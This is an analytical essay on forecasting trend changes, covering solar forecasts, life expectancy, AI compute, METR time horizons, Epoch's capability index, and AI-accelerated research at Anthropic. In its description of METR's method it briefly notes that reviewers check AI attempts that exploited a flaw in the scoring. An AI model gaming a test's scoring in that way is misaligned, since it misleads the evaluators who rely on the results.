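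A persistence forecast would have done better. Yearly additions rose from just under 40 gigawatts in 2013 to about 100 in 2018. Extending that percentage growth rate to 2025 gives nearly 400, which is a third too low but much closer than 100.

Growth in additions must slow eventually. If they kept growing by nearly 30% a year from 600 gigawatts, the world would add over 7,000 gigawatts in 2035, equal to most of its present generating capacity from all sources. The agency correctly expected a limit but misjudged, year after year, how near it was.

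In its recent forecasts, the IEA again expects solar additions to level off. In October 2025 it predicted about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar capacity for 2025 to 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). This averages 600 to 720 gigawatts a year, depending on whether 2025 is counted. The scenarios in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year. The agency's record is a reason to doubt these figures, but not to assume they are wrong. Additions are now six times as large as in 2018, and limits on how much midday power a grid can use matter more at this scale.

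### Life expectancy: broken ceilings and a real slowdown

Predictions of a maximum life expectancy failed for even longer. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted the highest life expectancy of women in any country for each year since 1840. It had risen in almost a straight line, by about three months a year, from 45 years in Sweden to nearly 85 in Japan. Because this growth is linear, a turning point here means a change in the yearly gain.

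During those 160 years, experts kept announcing ceilings on life expectancy. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not rise above about 65 years. Life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already higher, but Dublin did not have the figures. Oeppen and Vaupel found that the world's highest life expectancy passed a published ceiling within five years, on average. The experts had estimated how far medicine could reduce each cause of death, but they could not include treatments not yet invented.

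Oeppen and Vaupel suggested that record life expectancy would reach 100 years in about 2060 if the trend continued. The record has since fallen behind that trend, which would have put it above 90 in 2024, when women in Japan had a life expectancy of about 87.

A 2025 study explains part of the slowdown. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas examined life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months per birth year on average. They forecast gains of about two and a half to three and a half months per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000.

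Much of the slowdown is a forecast that new medicine could overturn, because most people born since 1939 in these countries are still alive. But more than half of it comes from slower gains in survival before the age of five, which are already on record. Early in the twentieth century, saving infants added decades to many lives. Now so few children die in rich countries that preventing all of those deaths would add only a few months to the average lifespan.

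This is much better evidence than the old ceilings because it identifies a source of growth that has almost run out and measures how much it used to contribute. It does not establish a new maximum. Faster progress against the diseases of old age could raise the yearly gain again, but it would have to be much faster than in the past to replace the gains that came from preventing child deaths.

### AI compute: a real acceleration, overestimated

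Forecasters can also correctly detect a turning point but get the new rate badly wrong. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Before then, it had doubled about every two years.

Later research confirmed the acceleration but not its size. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues used data on more than 120 AI systems and found a doubling time of about 20 months before 2010 and about six months afterwards. Epoch AI's more recent figure for the largest language models, a fivefold increase each year, equals a doubling time of just over five months. Over five years, compute grows 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but only 1,000-fold if it doubles every six.

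The 2018 estimate relied heavily on its last data point, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero of late 2017, which used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the series. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero used ten times as much compute as the trend implied, correcting for that would lengthen the estimated doubling time to 4.1 months. A series of record values is especially prone to this problem because analysts often estimate the trend just after a striking new record.

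The error was clear by May 2020, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-3, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold in that time, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Calculating the cost would have cast doubt on the rate immediately. Computing power that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, spending has to grow 7.7-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2017 would have led to one costing about $270 billion in 2022, more than any AI developer could have paid. The same check is useful for the faster growth in AI capability measures since about 2024, although better algorithms can raise capability without a matching rise in spending.

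## Measures of AI capability, 2019 to 2026

Trends in AI capability are hard to judge because the records are only a few years long, people disagree about the unit of measurement, and the newest data points, which matter most, are the least certain. Two measures cover enough AI models to show a trend: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many separate tests.

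### How METR computes a time horizon

To set a human time for each of its tasks, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is one hour. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

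Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers check for attempts that exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

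OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length may still always succeed at some and always fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AI models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Six attempts at one task are therefore much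 less informative than single attempts at six tasks.

METR calculates the horizons without using release dates and plots them against those dates afterwards, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results.

### How Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Because scores have a ceiling, most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that also lets exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a:

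expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a steepness of 0.1:

| Ability of the AI model | Easy benchmark (b = 120) | Hard benchmark (b = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 2% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The easy benchmark separates the two weakest models clearly but barely separates the two strongest. Epoch AI has only the scores, so it uses a computer to find the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can appear on the same scale without having taken any of the same tests, as long as models released in between took some of each one's tests.

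The size of a point on the index is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% better. A percentage growth rate is therefore meaningless, and steady progress means gaining a constant number of points per year. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas a time horizon has a unit people understand.

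### Seven months, and doubts about a speed-up

Kwa, West and colleagues published the first time horizon trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly 50 minutes. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. They noted that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

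In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 to that point, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

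GPT-5 also prompted claims that AI progress was stalling. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that the 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25, which was the closest the time horizon data came to supporting those claims. Another user called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which the growth rate keeps rising. The scenario's graph put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025.

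That user was right about 2025. In November the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and an 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% one. Progress fell short of the accelerating forecast, but it did not stall. In the slowest stretch of the year, the 50% horizon rose from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April to 173 minutes for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, a doubling time of about eight months, which is close to the long-run average. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 289 minutes, and the doubling time since o3 fell to four and a half months. An estimate of the trend based on only the latest two or three points could therefore have changed substantially within a week.

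### The faster estimates of 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times before and after the change were:

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
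| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR didn't retest the models released before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. On the new tasks, METR's 95% interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The estimate since 2024 uses even less data, and METR gives no interval for it.

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 article on LessWrong, accepted the faster pace but predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on this can increase the amount tenfold in a year without spending much more overall. A second tenfold increase the next year would use all of its training compute, and after that reinforcement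 learning could grow only as fast as the total. Scott Alexander asked sceptics to give this kind of specific reason for a slowdown.

The measure became imprecise before anyone could check the forecast. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end equals METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress in two and a half months, and the high end would mean a twelvefold gain. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

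The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 110 days. This is longer than January's 89 days and just inside January's interval for the period since 2023. The update is therefore better evidence that the fast pace had continued than that it had increased again. The predicted slowdown had not clearly happened by then, though the forecast allowed until the end of 2027.

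The update also included work that a computer can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability on these tasks, but a single round of testing can't show how fast that ability is growing.

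### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

The doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 suggest a turning point, but someone had to choose the starting years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, instead compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
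- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AI models write machine-learning code

It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Linear | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented linear | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
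| Quadratic | A rate that rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | A rate that becomes infinite at some date |

Because the horizons are expressed as logarithms, the linear curve represents exponential growth in the horizon. The curves below it in the table allow the growth rate to increase. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in 2024.

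Epoch AI tested the curves with a series of hindcasts, using an expanding window. For the time horizon, it first fitted all eight curves to data up to January 2024 and measured their errors on later models. It then added one data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first windows for the other measures ended between June 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI recorded errors for the next data point and for periods of three, six, nine and twelve months, and had chosen six months in advance as the main test. This procedure penalises needlessly flexible curves.

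Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. One of these carried the latest record forward, and the other drew a straight line between records. Finally, Epoch AI dropped individual data points, or blocks of the daily data, to see whether the best curve changed. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

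Three of the four measures had accelerated. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted them best overall. These trends showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then progress two to three times as fast as among other models. For any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't give a precise new rate or show whether the rate is still rising.

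The success of the reasoning split doesn't mean that a forecaster could have predicted the change, because nobody had a second line to fit before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI chose the split after seeing that progress had sped up, which makes it somewhat like testing for a break in a year picked from the graph. The split is still a better choice than such a date, because it corresponds to a known change in how developers trained AI models. Epoch AI adds that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. The split can't separate their effects.

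The three measures that show acceleration are not independent of one another. They cover many of the same AI models and mostly test programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

### Why WeirdML differed

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, whereas recent training has focused on models that can run programs, read the errors and try again. If so, reinforcement learning sped up progress much more in the kind of work that developers trained for than elsewhere.

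Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may also have accelerated without the test detecting it. The benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes the earlier rate of progress hard to estimate. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration was narrow. A stronger test would need several benchmarks in other fields, each with a long record from before 2024. Epoch AI names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

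### A change in AI or a change in the ruler

Some of the measured acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or one doubling every 172 days. On the new tasks, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this made little difference.

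However, the new tasks can't account for the whole acceleration, because the old tasks show it too. On the old tasks, the doubling time is 196 days over the full period but 109 days since 2024.

Human completion times are another possible source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that three people failed and a fourth finished in two hours counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That is less than two months of progress at the current pace, and it hardly changes the doubling time. The same was true of the other errors in human times that ErnestScribbler tested.

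Mistakes in the curve fitting have had small effects as well. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Since the horizon had doubled about eight times in two years, lowering the latest model's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time by only about 4%.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm of that time, log₂(t), with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much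 smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the flexible curve was better and not just more flexible, they sorted the tasks into 79 families, hid a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the results on the hidden ones. Both versions of their model did better than METR's type of curve on all twelve scores. The improvement was greatest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the most capable models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

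This matters for the trend since 2023, which starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, in the range where horizons are least meaningful. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and stretched the scale to match, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR's trend line may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

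The same work gives a reason for caution about the November update. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time humans take on tasks longer than those already tested. If tasks of 20 to 100 hours are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could rise quickly through that range without any unusual advance. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could appear to stall.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that METR's data can't show whether growth is exponential or faster. Moss also thinks METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true figure more than the easy ones raise it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold error delays a forecast by only a year. METR accepts part of the criticism. Its curve has only two constants, so it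 can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

Defining the time horizon differently can change how fast it grows. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest task at which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50%-success horizon over the same period.

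The gap arises mostly because people also fail more often at longer tasks. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers a person's log-odds of success by 0.3 and an AI model's by 0.5. If the AI's log-odds then improve by 1 at every length, its 50% horizon doubles twice (1/0.5), while the task length at which it falls below human reliability doubles five times (1/(0.5 − 0.3)). As the two slopes get closer, that length approaches infinity. The human comparison is a sensible way to estimate when AI will match people, but its growth rate is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

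Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, "AI is improving twice as fast" has no definite meaning. Lewis is right about capability in general, but a forecaster can still say that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling nearly twice as fast as before, because that claim is about one measure. A smooth change of scale could turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it would not easily produce a sudden step and a steeper slope just when reasoning models arrived.

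Progress on programming and mathematics probably accelerated after 2023, but the new tasks exaggerated the change. METR's figure of 3.6 months could easily be off by several weeks.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

Growth rates alone can't show why progress sped up, so METR studied the question inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released.

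METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
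| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Overall range that would not surprise METR | 1.3× to 3× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

It also matters whether capability jumped once or began growing faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. Mythos models are larger than the company's earlier Opus models, and the increase in size could produce a one-time jump. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in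 *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, growth did speed up, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

Another problem is that more than half of the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Suppose reasoning models improve 2.5 times as fast as earlier ones, the middle of Epoch AI's range. A period with about 60% of its time at the old pace and 40% at the new one would then average 1.6 times the old rate. Later progress at the reasoning pace would look like a speed-up of more than 1.5 times, even if the pace had not changed since reasoning models arrived. The one-off jump that Epoch AI found would raise the earlier average and shrink this effect, but some of the 1.9 could still come from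 the change in 2024 rather than a later one.

### What the assessment adds about causes

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

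Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

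Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. The published data support the claim that progress sped up, but without METR's reasons, the claim that AI caused it depends largely on trusting its judgement. There is some reason to trust METR, since it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its AI models and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

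Cotra also calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for capability to grow twice as fast. Capability grows at a rate m from better algorithms and at a rate c from more training compute. For the total to double while c stays the same, algorithms must improve at a rate of 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times as fast if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, and 3 times if it had contributed equally. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up is uncertain.

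Better algorithms depend on both researchers and experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, effective research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the requirement to roughly ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal AI models make them about 12 times as productive.

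The match is less impressive than it looks, because the range depends on the weight given to researchers and the staff's figure is an impression rather than a measurement. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 6 to 16. Still, the calculation shows that AI could not have doubled the pace of progress on its own if it only doubled each researcher's output. METR's explanation therefore requires AI to have had a very large effect on research work.

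According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The estimate of 1.9 has a range from 1.1 to 2.9, so it can't show whether progress has reached that threshold, though Cotra thinks it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

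METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. Part of the dispute should be testable from published scores. In dprkay's version of the graph, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Mythos was a single jump, growth should return to the earlier rate, leaving scores about seven points below the fast trend after six months. If AI assistance is the main cause, growth should stay fast or speed up further as the models doing the research improve.

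## From a steady measure to change in the world

People who follow AI time horizons usually care about other outcomes, such as how much research AI will do or how fast the economy will grow. Before test results can lead to those outcomes, AI that does well on tests has to be useful in real work, and that work has to raise output. If both steps take a fixed time, the outcome follows the same trend later; otherwise, it can grow at a different rate.

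### Test tasks and staff tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how well the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, handle work that its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

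In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this data and similar data from Google to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam does not distrust technology trends in general. Introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith credits him with having foreseen, by 2011, the boom in solar power and batteries.

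METR's measurements are unreliable for the newest models, so Naam used time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each company, the table shows how many times longer various time horizons are than the staff tasks its AI completes 80% of the time.

| Horizon at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's staff tasks | Compared with Google's staff tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for the same AI model | 33× | 41× |
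| Estimated for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133× | 177× |
| Forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario | 111× | 114× |

The middle row implies that the staff tasks were about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it has the same model on both sides. It also addresses one objection Naam lists, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies.

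Even the 33-fold gap may be too high, because METR's and OpenAI's human times may refer to different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. In a small check that Kwa, West and colleagues reported in 2025, such people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold.

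Naam also lists the objection that some tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers give an agent are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then complete 94% of the rest. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon more than fivefold but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

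One bias has the opposite effect. Researchers presumably don't give an agent the tasks they expect it to fail, so its success rate across all their work would be lower than the published rate.

The gap is probably real. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself found that its models did worse on staff tasks than on METR's original tasks. But the gap could be anywhere from a few-fold to several dozen-fold, and its size is hardest to judge at the 80% success level.

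### A fixed gap or a widening one

If the horizon in real work stays a constant factor G below the test horizon, it reaches each length later by

delay = d·log₂(G),

where d is the doubling time. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of 18 months and a 41-fold gap is a delay of 19.

This brings Naam close to an opponent, Todd (2026), on the size of the gap. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check, and says that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Two years at METR's pace is a 100-fold gap, larger than Naam's 33 or 41. They disagree about how fast AI is improving on these tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon for staff tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply, and concludes that the gap is widening.

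A widening gap would cause much larger forecast errors. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every 7.2 months, a 33-fold gap between them grows to more than 300-fold in two years.

The last two rows below are a rough check based on OpenAI's success rates. They come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two rates for each month, with each band's logarithmic midpoint as the task length.

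| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, the gap between tests and real work seems to be widening fast, as Naam says, while at 50% the horizon for real work grows almost as fast as the horizon for tests. But the 80% figures depend on extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the two bands. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have nearly tripled by October. If they had completed 11%, it would have fallen. Under the same changes, the doubling time of the 50% horizon varies only between 3.6 and 7 months, so it could still match METR's pace.

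OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Between August and mid-October, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving finished models. If monitoring grew from a third of these tasks to two thirds, their combined success rate would rise from 43% to 61% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more might instead give them harder work, which would hide an improvement.

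Some evidence points to progress on work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Todd concedes that a few abilities, including research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

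A forecaster should therefore allow for a slower rate as well as a delay. Starting from a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, agents would reach tasks that take a person a month of full-time work in just under two years if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in more than three and a half years if it doubled every seven months.

### From finished tasks to faster research

An agent can finish many tasks without speeding up the project as a whole. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. If an hour of agent time accomplished as much as an hour of human time, each researcher, together with their agents, would now do the work of nearly seven people.

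OpenAI's staff put the value much lower. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% would have to be 1.67 times as productive to match the full team's output. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that running time is a poor measure of what agents contribute. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

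The work that AI does not do also limits the gain. If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − f).

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if that 26% had taken no human time, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The same calculation gives a speedup of 2 times at 50% and 10 times at 90%. AI's share of the work can therefore rise steadily for years with little visible effect on the speed of research before the effect becomes very large.

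Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of it. By contrast, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both findings may be right, because METR measured how quickly models improved on benchmarks, and Google and Anthropic may use AI differently.

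### Electricity and computers

The economy has far more parts than an AI laboratory, and new technologies have taken decades to affect its output. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced how US factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

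Early adopters gained little because they used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to build one while the old factory still made money. Annual growth in manufacturing productivity rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase.

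David was responding to the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then, chip density had risen about 250-fold since 1971, while US productivity was growing more slowly than before. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about ten years later. Chip density doubled about every two years throughout, so even a perfect forecast of it would not have helped anyone predict either change.

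Two famous cases are not enough to establish a typical delay. They may be unusually slow, because economists had no paradox to explain when a technology raised output quickly. The computer case is also mixed, because part of the acceleration in the 1990s came from the factories that made computers and chips, which did not have to wait for other companies to reorganise.

### Why the technology and the economy can grow so differently

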